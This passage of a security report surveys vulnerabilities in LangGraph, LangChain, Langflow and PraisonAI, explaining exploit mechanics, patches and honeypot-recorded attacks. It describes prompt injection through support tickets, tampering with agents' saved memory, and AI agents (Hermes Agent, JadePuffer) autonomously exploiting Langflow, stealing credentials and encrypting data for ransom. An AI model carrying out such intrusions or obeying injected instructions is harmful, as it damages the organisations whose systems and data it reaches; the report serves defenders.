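GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) describes the msgpack flaw as only a defense-in-depth issue, because an attacker must be able to change the saved checkpoints, and someone who can do that has usually broken in already. Porat's attack works without that access. The invented row appears only in the query's results and is never written to the database, so an investigator who later looks for altered rows will find none.

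By the time that advisory came out in March 2026, the filter fix had blocked Porat's attack for anyone who had installed it, which may explain the advisory's statement that LangGraph's maintainers knew of no practical attack. The separate severity scores understate the risk of the two flaws combined, which give an attacker full control of the agent's process. The filter flaw scores 7.3 and is rated as a local attack, although a history search on a web server can be reached over the network. The msgpack flaw is rated moderate.

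Check Point, where Porat published the research, says the combined attack works with either the SQLite or the Redis checkpointer. The evidence for Redis is weaker. Porat explains only the SQLite version step by step, and GitLab's record of the Redis flaw mentions bypassed access controls but not invented rows. That record also covers a JavaScript package, whereas the line that runs the code is in Python. Redis users should still upgrade.

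### Versions and a setting

| Flaw | Affected part | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | Filter keys in the SQLite checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Filter keys and values in the Redis checkpointer | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2025-64439 | JSON reader, with any checkpointer that uses the default serializer | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
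| CVE-2026-28277 | Msgpack reader, with any persistent checkpointer | langgraph 1.0.10, plus strict mode |

Version 1.0.10 only partly fixes the msgpack flaw, according to the advisory, though Check Point describes it as resolved. By default, the new version still rebuilds any type it finds and only logs a warning about unfamiliar ones. To block them, the owner has to set the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true or supply an allowlist. LangChain's *langgraph.checkpoint.sqlite*, the reference page for the SQLite checkpointer, tells developers to do one or the other.

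Strict mode permits a built-in set of safe types, such as dates and decimals. LangGraph adds the types that the developer declared for the agent's state, so if the pizza agent declares a special type for sizes, its old orders will still load. There are two gaps to check for. Some checkpointers can't receive the list of declared types, so LangGraph may skip the restriction with a warning. A developer's own unpacking function can also bypass the restriction.

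Porat says the msgpack fix is in langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1, but the advisory lists the main langgraph package, so owners should check both. For langgraph-checkpoint, 4.1.1 is the better target because of a later flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), published two weeks after Porat's research, JSON checkpoints could still rebuild unexpected objects and might run code if someone altered the stored data. Porat had written that the JSON route did not lead to code execution.

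LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL and doesn't let customers install their own checkpointer, so the filter flaw couldn't affect it. LangChain also recommends PostgreSQL for production and SQLite for development, which should have protected many public applications. Some small ones probably still run on SQLite, since the reference page also suggests it for "lightweight deployments". Check Point adds that self-hosted LangGraph comes without a login, so unless the developer adds one, anyone who can reach the server may be able to use the history search.

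Porat reported the filter and msgpack flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the filter flaw in three weeks and the msgpack flaw in three and a half months. Several researchers found the flaws independently. Tokarev reported the filter flaw one day after its advisory appeared, according to Tokarev's own dates.

### Prompt files that name other files

Developers with many prompts often keep them in separate files, which LangChain loads with `load_prompt()` or `load_prompt_from_config()`. A prompt configuration can include worked examples for the model to imitate, or give the name of a file that contains them:

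```json
{"_type": "few_shot", "examples": "examples.json"}
```

LangChain opened whatever file path a prompt gave for its template or examples. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026), it restricted only the file extension, to .txt for templates and .json or .yaml for examples. On a platform where users share prompts, an attacker could publish a useful-looking prompt that loaded its examples from a settings file on the server. To read the file's contents, the attacker would then have to see the loaded prompt or get the model to repeat its examples.

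The limit on extensions still allows access to files that may contain secrets. JSON and YAML are common formats for program settings, which often include passwords and keys for other services. Docker, for instance, can store its login details for software registries in config.json. Tokarev also lists AWS credentials and Terraform state files as examples, but LangChain would have refused both, because by default AWS credentials files have no extension and Terraform state files end in .tfstate.

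The fix is in langchain-core 1.2.22. Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* says that the loader now rejects absolute paths and any path containing "..", unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_paths` to True. Plain names like `examples.json` still have to work, so an untrusted prompt can presumably still name a settings file in the application's working folder. LangChain has also deprecated both functions and directs developers to `load()` and `loads()`, which are central to the LangGrinch flaw and must also be used carefully.

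Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fixed only LangGrinch, although Tokarev's closing advice lists them as safe from this flaw. The path fix came out more than three months later, on 26 March 2026, and CodSpeed, a service that measures software performance, shows that LangChain has since merged it into the older 0.3 line. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) also lists fixes in two Red Hat products, Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI.

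### Old bugs and agent memory

Tokarev calls these flaws classic application-security bugs in AI infrastructure, which is a fair description of their causes. An attacker can exploit the history search without understanding models, and web programmers have used placeholders and path checks for decades. LangGraph's developers also knew to use placeholders, since they used them for the filter values.

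A flaw published in August 2026 exposed users' memories even though the query used placeholders correctly. LangGraph's store gives each user a namespace, a label such as `memories.alice`, and finds that user's memories by matching the beginning of the label. PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-3636* (2026) explains that an ordinary search for `memories.alice` also returned the memories of a user called alice2. This flaw did affect LangChain's hosted service. The fix requires either an exact match or a dot after the name. Applications that label users with fixed-length random identifiers were generally safe already. Prefix matching is also an old mistake, but here it could put one customer's remembered conversations into another customer's agent.

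A hostile row does more damage in saved agent state than in an ordinary customer table, where it usually produces wrong information on a screen. LangGraph turns each row of saved state back into working objects, so reading a row can run code. Web applications that store serialized login sessions have had the same problem, but agent frameworks are more exposed because they save and reload their state constantly during normal work.

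The other difference is that an agent acts on its saved memory. If someone edits a saved conversation to show that a customer was promised a refund, the model may later pay it, even if the server no longer has any faulty code. Ruflo, a platform that runs groups of coding agents, had a flaw in 2026 that let strangers run code and alter the agents' memory. Its developers released a fix within 24 hours, but SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) warns that the altered memory can still influence the agents after the upgrade. Owners were told to audit the memory and replace their keys.

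The same applies to a LangGraph database that an attacker has been able to write to. The owner should delete the suspect threads or restore a backup from before the attack. Replaying a thread to find out what happened is risky because LangGraph repeats every later model call and outside request. Without strict mode, even loading an altered checkpoint can run the attacker's code.

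## Langflow: repeated code execution without a login

Langflow is a web application in which people build agents by connecting boxes on a canvas. Each box is a component, such as a prompt, a model or a search tool, and a set of connected components is a flow. Every component runs Python code that users can open and edit. Anyone with an account can therefore run code on the server by design, whereas an attacker in LangGraph had to combine two flaws to get from a history search to running code. This makes a Langflow server's security depend almost entirely on its login.

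From April 2025 to October 2026, researchers and attackers kept finding ways around Langflow's login. The developers fixed each one, but several fixes were incomplete. Langflow is open source, and IBM receives its vulnerability reports. The project grew from about 50,000 GitHub stars in April 2025 to 145,000 in March 2026.

### A server that runs its users' code

Reduced to its essentials, a component that adds tax to a price might look like this:

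```python
def add_tax(price):
    return round(price * 1.2, 2)
```

When a user runs a flow containing this component, the server runs the function. The user could write a function that reads the server's files. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature" and notes that Langflow deliberately does not sandbox it. That is reasonable for someone using Langflow on their own laptop, where they could run Python anyway. On a shared server, it gives every user the permissions of the server's process, which usually holds keys to model providers and databases.

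It also makes some vulnerability reports hard to interpret. Sunkavally, of the security company Horizon3.ai, considers four Langflow CVEs from 2024 "questionable" because they seem to require that the attacker already has an account or that the owner has turned off the login. Sunkavally also questions why Langflow distinguishes superusers, its administrators, from regular users, since a regular user who can run code on the server can become a superuser. Horizon3.ai therefore looked for a more serious flaw, one that would let someone without an account run code on a server with its login turned on.

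### CVE-2025-3248: a check that ran the code it was checking

Sunkavally found one within minutes of opening the source code. Langflow had a function for checking whether a component's Python was valid, and anyone could send code to it without logging in. The function parsed the code into a syntax tree, imported the modules it named, and passed each function definition to exec():

```python
for node in ast.parse(code).body:
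    if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef):
        exec(compile(ast.Module([node], []), "check", "exec"))
```

This looks safer than it is. Defining a function in Python doesn't run the function's body, so the developers could have expected `exec()` to do nothing here except report errors. But Python evaluates some parts of a definition immediately. For example:

```python
def greet(name=print("Checking")):
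    return "Hello"
```

Python evaluates the default value of `name` as soon as it reaches the definition, so it prints "Checking" even though nothing calls `greet`. It also evaluates decorators at that point, which are expressions written above a function to change how it behaves. An attacker can put any expression in either place. Sunkavally used a decorator, and another researcher soon published a version that used a default value.

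`ast.parse()` can find syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, without running the code, so a syntax check doesn't need `exec()`. Running the function definition also catches a few other mistakes, such as a default value that refers to an undefined name, but this benefit is small compared with the risk.

Langflow 1.3.0 kept the exec() call but required a login to reach it. On servers that enforced the login, this blocked attackers who had no session. Anyone who could get a session could still run code through the checking function, including later attackers who found other ways to get one.

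Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on 22 February 2025 and tried three more channels before DataStax, the company then behind Langflow, acknowledged it four days later. The developers merged the fix on 5 March but released it only on 31 March, so for 26 days the fix was visible in the public code but not included in any release. The CVE record appeared on 7 April, and a third party published an exploit two days later. At that time Censys, an internet-scanning company, could see more than 500 Langflow servers.

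### CVE-2026-33017: a public flow that the caller could replace

A Langflow user can publish a flow so that people without accounts can use it. Suppose a bakery publishes an agent that answers questions about its opening hours. When a customer opens the chat, three things should happen:

1. The customer's browser sends the server the identifier of the bakery's flow.
2. The server loads that flow from its database.
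3. The server builds the flow, which includes running its components' code.

The customer chooses which flow to run, and the bakery has decided what is in it. But the request could also carry an optional field called `data`, containing a complete flow. If the field was there, the server used it and ignored the stored flow:

```python
flow = request.data or database.load(flow_id)
build(flow)
```

Such a field is useful in the editor, where a logged-in user may want to test changes before saving them. On a public address, it let anyone supply components containing their own Python code, which Langflow passed to exec(), as it had in the checking function. The login check from version 1.3.0 didn't prevent this because it protected only one of the routes to exec(). The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) quotes Langflow's advisory, which describes the caller's version as "attacker-controlled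 flow data" and gives the flaw a score of 9.3.

The direct fix is to ignore any flow the caller sends and always load the stored one. Requiring a login wouldn't work, because public flows are for people who don't have one. A published flow may still contain a component that writes and runs code in response to a visitor's question, so Langflow also checks public flows for such components.

That check used an incomplete blocklist. IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (July 2026) lists three agent components that the check failed to block, including one that answers questions about CSV files (CVE-2026-13448). PALChain's earlier blocklist of Python names had the same problem. IBM gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1 and rates the attack as relatively complex, perhaps because it depends on which components a published flow contains.

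In August, IBM disclosed another flaw at the same public endpoint. Langflow passed the contents of the request's field for attached files to the storage system without checking them, which let anyone read files from the server without logging in (CVE-2026-18899). By then the developers had fixed three separate flaws in one function, each involving what a visitor without an account could send to it or reach through it.

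### A web page, an upload and the code check again

An attack using CVE-2025-34291, which became public in December 2025, starts in the browser of a logged-in user. Langflow accepted requests from pages on any website and let the browser attach the user's login cookie, so an attacker's page could request a new access token and read the reply. The attacker could then use the token to run code as the user. The user has to visit the attacker's page, but the attack can reach a server that isn't on the public internet because the request comes from the user's browser.

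The flaw's record lists versions through 1.6.9 as affected. But in July 2026, IBM reported that the default settings in versions through 1.10.0 accepted requests from any website, and warned that a web page could use them to steal tokens. The fix seems to have blocked one way of exploiting those settings but left the settings unchanged.

CVE-2026-5027 is in the file upload function. The server used an uploaded file's name without checking it, so a name containing ".." could place the file outside the intended folder. *Langflow flaw* (Sandle, 2026) describes the result as the ability to write files to arbitrary locations. As with Semantic Kernel's download function, an attacker who can choose the location can replace a file that the machine will later run. The server should discard any folders in the name or generate a new name.

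CVE-2026-0768 is another flaw in Langflow's code check. According to its public description, Langflow runs the Python it receives in the `code` field of a validation request without requiring a login. That description is almost identical to that of the flaw version 1.3.0 was meant to fix. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on it on 1 September 2026. Strangers may still have been able to reach a function that required a login because many Langflow servers logged them in automatically.

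### Automatic login

When Langflow's `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` setting is on, the server treats every visitor as a superuser without asking for a password. This lets a newcomer install Langflow on a laptop and start building straight away. According to a description in Langflow's code, the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments." But the developers left it on by default through version 1.12.8, so anyone who put Langflow on a public server had to know to turn it off.

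In July 2026, IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* described CVE-2026-9103, a vulnerability that let any caller obtain a superuser token valid for 365 days. Because the token lasts so long, turning off automatic login may not immediately lock out someone who obtained one the week before.

A second bulletin from the same day, IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), covers CVE-2026-9198. The attacker gets a superuser token from automatic login and uses it to send code to the checking function. The login check there works correctly and accepts the request because the token is valid. The checking function then runs decorators and default values, as it did in 2025. IBM adds annotations, which note the type each value in a definition should have, as a third place where Python evaluates an expression.

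So a default installation remained open to essentially the 2025 attack for 15 months after version 1.3.0. Sunkavally wrote in April 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet had their login turned on, which would mean the flaw affected a minority of them. That may well have been right then, but Langflow's GitHub following nearly tripled over the next year, and new users are the most likely to keep a default.

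Turning the setting off did not fully secure Langflow. In the July bulletin on public flows, IBM also disclosed that Langflow had a built-in superuser name and password, which it enforced at startup even when the owner had configured others. A server could therefore have accepted a publicly known password even if its owner had chosen a strong one.

The same problem came back in August through MCP, the open standard for offering tools to AI applications. Langflow can offer its flows as MCP tools, and a project's owner can require callers to provide a key. By default, no key was required, and the code that decided which callers needed one did not account for that default setting. If the MCP Composer feature was on, Langflow treated callers without a key as the superuser. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes this as "an incomplete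 fix of a prior remediation".

### The October 2026 bulletin

On 28 October 2026, IBM disclosed four more flaws. Two of them, CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186, can be exploited without an account and have severity scores of 9.8. They affect every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8.

The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports IBM's brief descriptions of the flaws. IBM attributes CVE-2026-93680 to improper authentication and CVE-2026-110186 to improper control of code generation. It also describes one of the four flaws as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" and another as remote code execution "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration". Tool enumeration is the request an AI application sends to an MCP server for a list of its tools' names and descriptions. IBM doesn't explain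 how this request leads to code execution.

Judging by the types of error, the first description belongs to CVE-2026-93680 and the second to CVE-2026-110186. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) matches them the same way and presents the two vulnerabilities as a single attack chain. In Trent's account, an unauthenticated attacker gets a superuser session by requesting automatic login, because earlier fixes shortened the token's lifetime but still let anyone request one. The attacker then connects over MCP, finds tools for creating and running flows, and uses them to run a flow containing a Python component.

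This is plausible because it closely resembles the chain IBM confirmed in July, with MCP in place of the code check. But IBM doesn't say that the second flaw depends on the first, and it scores each as an attack that needs no account.

The public attack code for CVE-2026-93680 is a module in Metasploit, a widely used collection of security testing tools. The module connects to a Langflow server over MCP without credentials and lists the server's tools, but it runs no code. It therefore doesn't show whether an attacker could go on to execute code, which Trent calls the logical next step. The module's author tested it on version 1.8.4 with automatic login on and lists versions 1.5.0 through 1.11.4 as affected, a narrower range than IBM's.

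The difference matters to anyone who can't upgrade immediately. Turning off automatic login would stop the attack at its first step if Trent is right, but it may achieve nothing if the MCP flaw works by itself. IBM offers no workaround and doesn't say whether servers with automatic login off are safe, so owners shouldn't rely on the setting. They can block outside access to the server until they upgrade, which works in either case.

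The other two flaws in the bulletin require an account. The more serious, CVE-2026-110193, involves the Agentic Assistant, a feature that uses a model to write components. Someone with a low-privileged account can make the assistant produce or submit a component that runs operating system commands. Langflow scans assistant-written code for dangerous patterns, but the scan missed some. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution* covers earlier weaknesses in this scan, in versions through 1.10.3.

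### Upgrading to version 1.13.0

Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixes all four flaws and turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8, the newest release in the 1.12 line, came out the same day and still has the flaws.

The new default is probably the most useful change in Langflow's security record, because it protects owners who never read the documentation. It can also lock out people who relied on automatic login and never set a password, so Langflow advises them to prepare their account for password sign-in before upgrading. The Hacker News adds that anyone who can't sign in afterwards should follow the recovery steps rather than reinstall, because reinstalling can permanently delete their flows. Owners should back up the database, the uploaded files and Langflow's secret key first.

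For an owner trying to work out what an older server was exposed to, the main repairs fall into this order:

| Version | What it repaired | What a stranger could still use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3.0 | Access to the code check without a session | Automatic login, which supplied a session; replacement of public flows |
| 1.10.1 | The July chain of automatic login and the code check | Code-running components in public flows; the built-in superuser password |
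| 1.10.2 | The incomplete blocklist and the built-in password | MCP calls treated as the superuser's; file reading through public flows |
| 1.11.2 | Those MCP calls and file reads | The two critical flaws in the October bulletin |
| 1.13.0 | The October flaws | None of the flaws above |

The last row covers only known flaws. On 29 October, IBM published CVE records for another 29 Langflow vulnerabilities.

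### Why the repairs kept falling short

Most of these repairs added a check to one address on the Langflow server, but several addresses lead to code execution. After the developers put a login in front of the code check, the public flow address still led to exec(). The August bulletin describes another case, in which Langflow had replaced some older addresses for building flows with a newer one that checks that the flow belongs to the user making the request. The old addresses still worked without that check, so any logged-in user could run another customer's private flow (CVE-2026-19294).

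A safer design would reject every request without a valid session, except requests to a short list of addresses meant to be public. This allowlist, like the one in Semantic Kernel's repaired filter, would block anything the developers overlooked.

An allowlist wouldn't have stopped the attacks that used automatic login, because those attackers had valid sessions. The only remedy for those attacks was to stop giving sessions to strangers. IBM's bulletins imply that the developers needed at least two attempts to do that, probably because they wanted to keep the convenience of automatic login for people working on laptops.

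The remaining option is to isolate the code, as LangChain advised for PALChain. Langflow could run each flow in a container that holds only the keys that flow needs, so an attacker who broke into the bakery's opening-hours agent would not get the other flows' keys. This would be a large change, because Langflow's components run inside the server.

Langflow's list of known flaws has grown partly because the product gets more scrutiny. Its popularity attracts researchers, and IBM publishes bulletins for problems that a smaller project might fix without an announcement. IBM also sometimes assigns two identifiers to nearly the same attack, as it did with automatic login in July. The number of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how insecure Langflow is. Actual attacks are better evidence, because they show that a flaw can be exploited in practice.

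### Twenty hours in March 2026

The best-documented attacks followed the disclosure of CVE-2026-33017. Langflow published its advisory on GitHub on 17 March 2026, at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, the cloud security company Sysdig had set up honeypots, deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers that record what attackers do to them, in several regions. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives the times of the main events:

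| Time after the advisory | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 hours 59 minutes | First attempt to run code |
| 20 hours 34 minutes | Sustained scanning of several honeypots begins |
| 24 hours 50 minutes | An attacker copies a server's environment variables |

The first attempt came before anyone had published an exploit on GitHub. The advisory contained all the information the attackers needed, including the address of the vulnerable endpoint and the fact that the server would run code placed in a flow's components.

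The first four internet addresses to attack sent identical tests that ran a harmless command and reported the result to an outside server. The requests were labelled as coming from Nuclei, a common scanning tool, but Nuclei's official collection had no test for this flaw yet, so somebody had probably written one privately. A few hours later, another attacker used a custom script to list folders, read the system's list of user accounts and try to download a second program from a server prepared in advance. The most thorough attacker copied the environment variables, searched for databases and settings files, and read the files that held the application's secrets.

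On a typical Langflow server, those variables and files include database passwords, cloud credentials and API keys for model providers. An attacker can use these secrets on other systems long after the owner has patched Langflow. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) also reports that the first successful theft of sensitive data happened just before the 25-hour mark.

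Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses in 48 hours, but there may have been only two attackers. Sysdig thinks a single operator probably controlled the four scanning addresses. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so they probably shared an operator too. Sysdig doesn't attribute the attacks to any named group.

The honeypots were decoys, so these thefts show what attackers wanted and how fast they worked, but not how many real companies lost keys. Sysdig, which sells software that detects attacks in progress, concludes that such detection has become the primary defense. Its timestamps support at least part of that argument, since the first attempt came in less than a day, while organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, by Sysdig's figures. PraisonAI's users later had even less time to patch.

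Although Sysdig describes the attack as a single request, it also reports that the scanner first sent a request to create an empty flow. An attacker needs a flow because the vulnerable address contains a flow's identifier. A server normally wouldn't let someone create a flow without logging in, but a server with automatic login would. This default setting may therefore have made CVE-2026-33017 much easier to exploit on a large scale, even though the flaw doesn't depend on it.

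The advisory's detail also helped defenders. Sysdig advised owners who couldn't upgrade to block access to the vulnerable address, which they couldn't have done without knowing the address. A vaguer advisory might not have delayed attackers much, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of open-source code and find what changed.

### Later attacks and AI-driven intrusions

Other attackers have been more interested in controlling the machines than in stealing keys. Akamai, a content delivery company, found attackers using CVE-2025-3248 to install a version of Gafgyt, an old program that uses infected computers to flood other sites with traffic. A computer is equally useful for this whether or not it runs an agent builder.

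The security company VulnCheck ran real Langflow servers as bait. The first attacker it describes used the upload flaw, CVE-2026-5027, apparently to take credentials from the host.

Security Arsenal's *Langflow AI Pipeline Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 25 June 2026 and combined CVE-2026-33017 with a newer flaw, CVE-2026-55255, which gave attackers access to other customers' data on the same server. Security Arsenal is a vendor passing on reports from an online community, AlienVault OTX, so its account of attackers using the two flaws together is weaker evidence than Sysdig's recordings. CISA separately confirmed that attackers had exploited CVE-2026-55255.

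In several cases the attacker used an AI agent. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which an operator had given a task to Hermes Agent, running on a DeepSeek model, along with tools for finding machines on the internet. In the first phase, the agent tried to exploit CVE-2026-33017 on Langflow servers. Unit 42 recovered no human input after the initial task, so the agent may have worked alone, but an operator could have intervened without leaving a trace.

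An attacker whom Sysdig calls JadePuffer did much more damage. According to SecurityWeek's *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow*, JadePuffer entered an organisation through CVE-2025-3248 on a Langflow server open to the internet, and a language model agent carried out the attack. Penta Security's *Langflow Flaw Used by JadePuffer in AI Ransomware Attack* reports that the agent collected credentials, moved to a production server running Nacos (a service that stores settings for other programs), deleted database structures and encrypted 1,342 configuration items for ransom. The agent also adjusted its code when defenses hindered it.

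JadePuffer got in through the oldest flaw in this record, and installing version 1.3.0 with automatic login off would have blocked that route. The agent made the rest of the attack faster and more adaptable. The worst damage was on a different machine, so even an experimental Langflow server with nothing valuable on it can put other systems at risk if its credentials give access to them.

Trent writes that CVE-2025-3248 appeared in multiple ransomware campaigns, but only JadePuffer's has a detailed public account. Microsoft has since linked JadePuffer to attacks on its Azure cloud by a group it calls Storm-3168. The group used stolen accounts belonging to programs to explore systems and delete resources. Those accounts could have come from many places, so the link to JadePuffer doesn't show that the attackers got in through Langflow.

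The same caution applies to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (November 2026), which describes an AI-powered framework for penetration testing, or attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Microsoft names six groups that have abused ARTEX without permission: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Sleet" for North Korean state groups and "Typhoon" for Chinese ones. The six groups use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

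A Langflow server is a web application, so a tool like ARTEX could be used against one. However, the use of ARTEX by state groups isn't evidence that any of them has attacked Langflow. Microsoft describes several groups that share a tool rather than a single coordinated campaign.

### Langflow in the KEV catalog

The Hacker News counted six Langflow flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities as of 30 October 2026. Three of them are easy to identify:

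| Flaw | What it allows | Added to the catalog |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Running code through the code check | May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Access to other customers' data | July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Running code through automatic login and the code check | August 2026 |

ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, gives the July and August dates in *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) and *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also warned about CVE-2026-9198 in *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*. The other three entries probably include CVE-2026-33017. Sysdig noted on 19 March that CISA had not yet listed it, but the evidence of attacks was already strong.

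Neither of the critical flaws from the October bulletin was in CISA's catalog on 30 October, and Trent knew of no confirmed attacks on them as of early November. Their absence from the catalog is little reassurance to owners, because CISA can be slow to list a flaw that attackers are already using. Arghire reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 on 1 September, but CISA had apparently still not added it two months later, when the newest Langflow entry was the one from August.

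## PraisonAI: a server shipped with its login switched off

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running teams of agents. It has about 7,100 GitHub stars, a twentieth as many as Langflow. Its older web server includes a login check, but the developers switched it off in the code. Until version 4.6.34, anyone who could reach the server over a network could list its agents and start them. The Hacker News (2026) credits security researcher Shmulik Cohen with finding the flaw, CVE-2026-44338.

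### A check that lets everyone in

The server uses Flask, a Python library for web applications. Reduced to its essentials, the login check looked like this:

```python
AUTH_ENABLED = False
AUTH_TOKEN = None

def check_auth(request):
    if not AUTH_ENABLED:
        return True
    return request.token == AUTH_TOKEN
```

Because `AUTH_ENABLED` is False, `check_auth()` returns True before it looks at the caller's token. PraisonAI hardcoded these values, so an owner who wanted a login had to edit the code. A reviewer could easily miss the problem because both functions that need protection call `check_auth()`.

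The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), describes those two functions. One returns the list of agents and the name of the file that defines them. The other starts the workflow in that file. It requires a message but ignores the contents, so "Hello" and "Summarize this page" start the same work.

When an owner launched the server directly, it listened on the address 0.0.0.0, so it accepted connections from every network the machine belonged to. That may include only the household's devices if the machine is a laptop at home, but it can include the whole internet if it is a rented cloud server. PraisonAI's sample deployment configuration combined the same address with a disabled login and included no warning (Clark, *CVE-2026-44338*, 2026).

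### Why this is not code injection

PraisonAI's server discards the caller's text and runs the workflow its owner wrote, so there is no faulty quoting or parsing to fix. In Semantic Kernel's hotel finder, by contrast, an attacker's text became part of a Python program. The advisory classifies PraisonAI's flaw as CWE-306 (missing authentication) and CWE-1188 (insecure defaults). An attacker has less control here than in Langflow's public-flow flaw because they can't replace the owner's workflow with their own.

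The harm depends on what the owner has allowed the agents to do. Consider two deployments:

- A library's agent reads the morning's press releases and writes a summary for the staff. It has no other tools. A stranger who starts it gets, at most, a summary of public documents, and the library pays the model provider for the work. By starting it thousands of times, the stranger could run up a large bill or use up the library's quota.
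- A software company's agent holds credentials for the company's cloud account and deletes the test servers every evening. A stranger could start it at eleven in the morning, while the engineers are still using them.

The stranger can't tell the second agent to delete the customer database instead, because the server ignores the message. But if the agent also reads support tickets, the stranger could control it through prompt injection, by putting instructions in a ticket and then starting the agent without waiting for its evening run.

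Both deployments run the same software, so both get the same CVSS score of 7.3. The score is based on low damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which overstates the damage to the library and understates it for the software company. With the other ratings unchanged, the score would be 5.3 if the only damage were a minor loss of availability, and 9.8 if all three kinds of damage were high. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) gives 9.8 to the same disabled login in the servers that PraisonAI's deployment command generates, and notes that PraisonAI agents commonly have tools for running Python and shell commands.

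### Probes within four hours

GitHub published the advisory on 11 May 2026 at 13:56 UTC. Sysdig had decoy servers online, as it had in March, when it recorded attacks on Langflow within 20 hours of disclosure. Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, reports that a scanner reached the decoys at 17:32 and made two passes eight minutes apart, each of about 70 requests in 50 seconds.

The first pass looked for common web server mistakes, such as exposed settings files and administration pages. The second looked for MCP settings and signs of agent software, including a file that gives PraisonAI's version. At 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory, the scanner requested PraisonAI's list of agents without credentials. It identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0" and repeated the request 37 seconds later.

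The scanner never tried to start a workflow. Clark thinks it was confirming that the flaw worked and recording the address for later use, perhaps by a different tool. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* reports "exploitation attempts", and the title of Clark's post mentions "rapid exploitation". Readers could easily take this wording to mean that somebody had run a company's agents, which Sysdig did not record. The wording is defensible in a narrow sense, since the agent list was one of the two things the login should have protected.

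As with Langflow, the decoys recorded what visitors requested and when, but not how many real PraisonAI servers the scanner found or what its operator did with the results. All the traffic came from a single address at a hosting company. The operator may not have been a criminal, because security companies and researchers also scan the internet, and anyone can choose a name like CVE-Detector.

The figure of 3 hours and 44 minutes also depends on counting from GitHub's advisory. OSV's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) shows that the CVE record was published three days earlier, on 8 May at 13:35 UTC, so whoever wrote the scanner may have had more than 76 hours to add this test. That is still very little time for an owner to respond, particularly if no repaired version was available. Clark says 4.6.33, a vulnerable version, was the newest on PyPI, the standard source of Python packages, when the advisory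 appeared. According to PYSEC-2026-465, it was still the newest on 16 May.

With the login off, a stranger's request looks the same in the application's logs as a colleague's, so an owner can't easily tell afterwards whether a stranger used the server. Clark suggests replacing any credentials that the agents' file refers to and checking the model provider's bills from 11 May onward. Checking the bills from 8 May would be safer.

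### Version 4.6.34 and the other PraisonAI servers

The flaw affects versions 2.5.6 through 4.6.33. PraisonAI's *API Server Authentication* describes two changes to generated servers in version 4.6.34. Callers now need a token. If the owner hasn't set one, the server creates a random token at startup and prints it in the owner's terminal. The default address also changed from 0.0.0.0 to 127.0.0.1, so by default the server accepts connections only from the same machine.

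The random token is a good solution to the problem that led Langflow to log visitors in automatically. A newcomer still doesn't have to set up an account or choose a password, but a stranger who finds the server can't use it. The same guide's section "I just want my old setup back" gives the two settings that undo the change, so an owner who goes back to the old behavior does so deliberately.

PraisonAI has several other ways to start a server, and most of them had login problems of their own:

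| Server | Fault in the login | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server | It accepted any token it didn't recognize | 4.5.97 |
| Older Flask server | The code switched the login off | 4.6.34 |
| Servers made by the deployment command | The login was off by default | 4.6.34 or 4.6.40 |
| Call server | It admitted everyone if the owner set no token | 4.6.40 |
| Server started with `serve agents` | It accepted a key but never checked it | 4.6.58 |

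The first row, from OSV's *CVE-2026-34953* (2026), describes a faulty check, unlike the one that the developers had switched off. The server looked up the caller's token in a list that was empty by default and accepted any token that wasn't on it, so a made-up token worked.

For the third row, PraisonAI's guide says that version 4.6.34 turned the login on, but PYSEC-2026-465 lists every version before 4.6.40 as affected. Version 4.6.40 also fixes a call server flaw that Rapid7 describes, so it is the better upgrade even if the guide is right.

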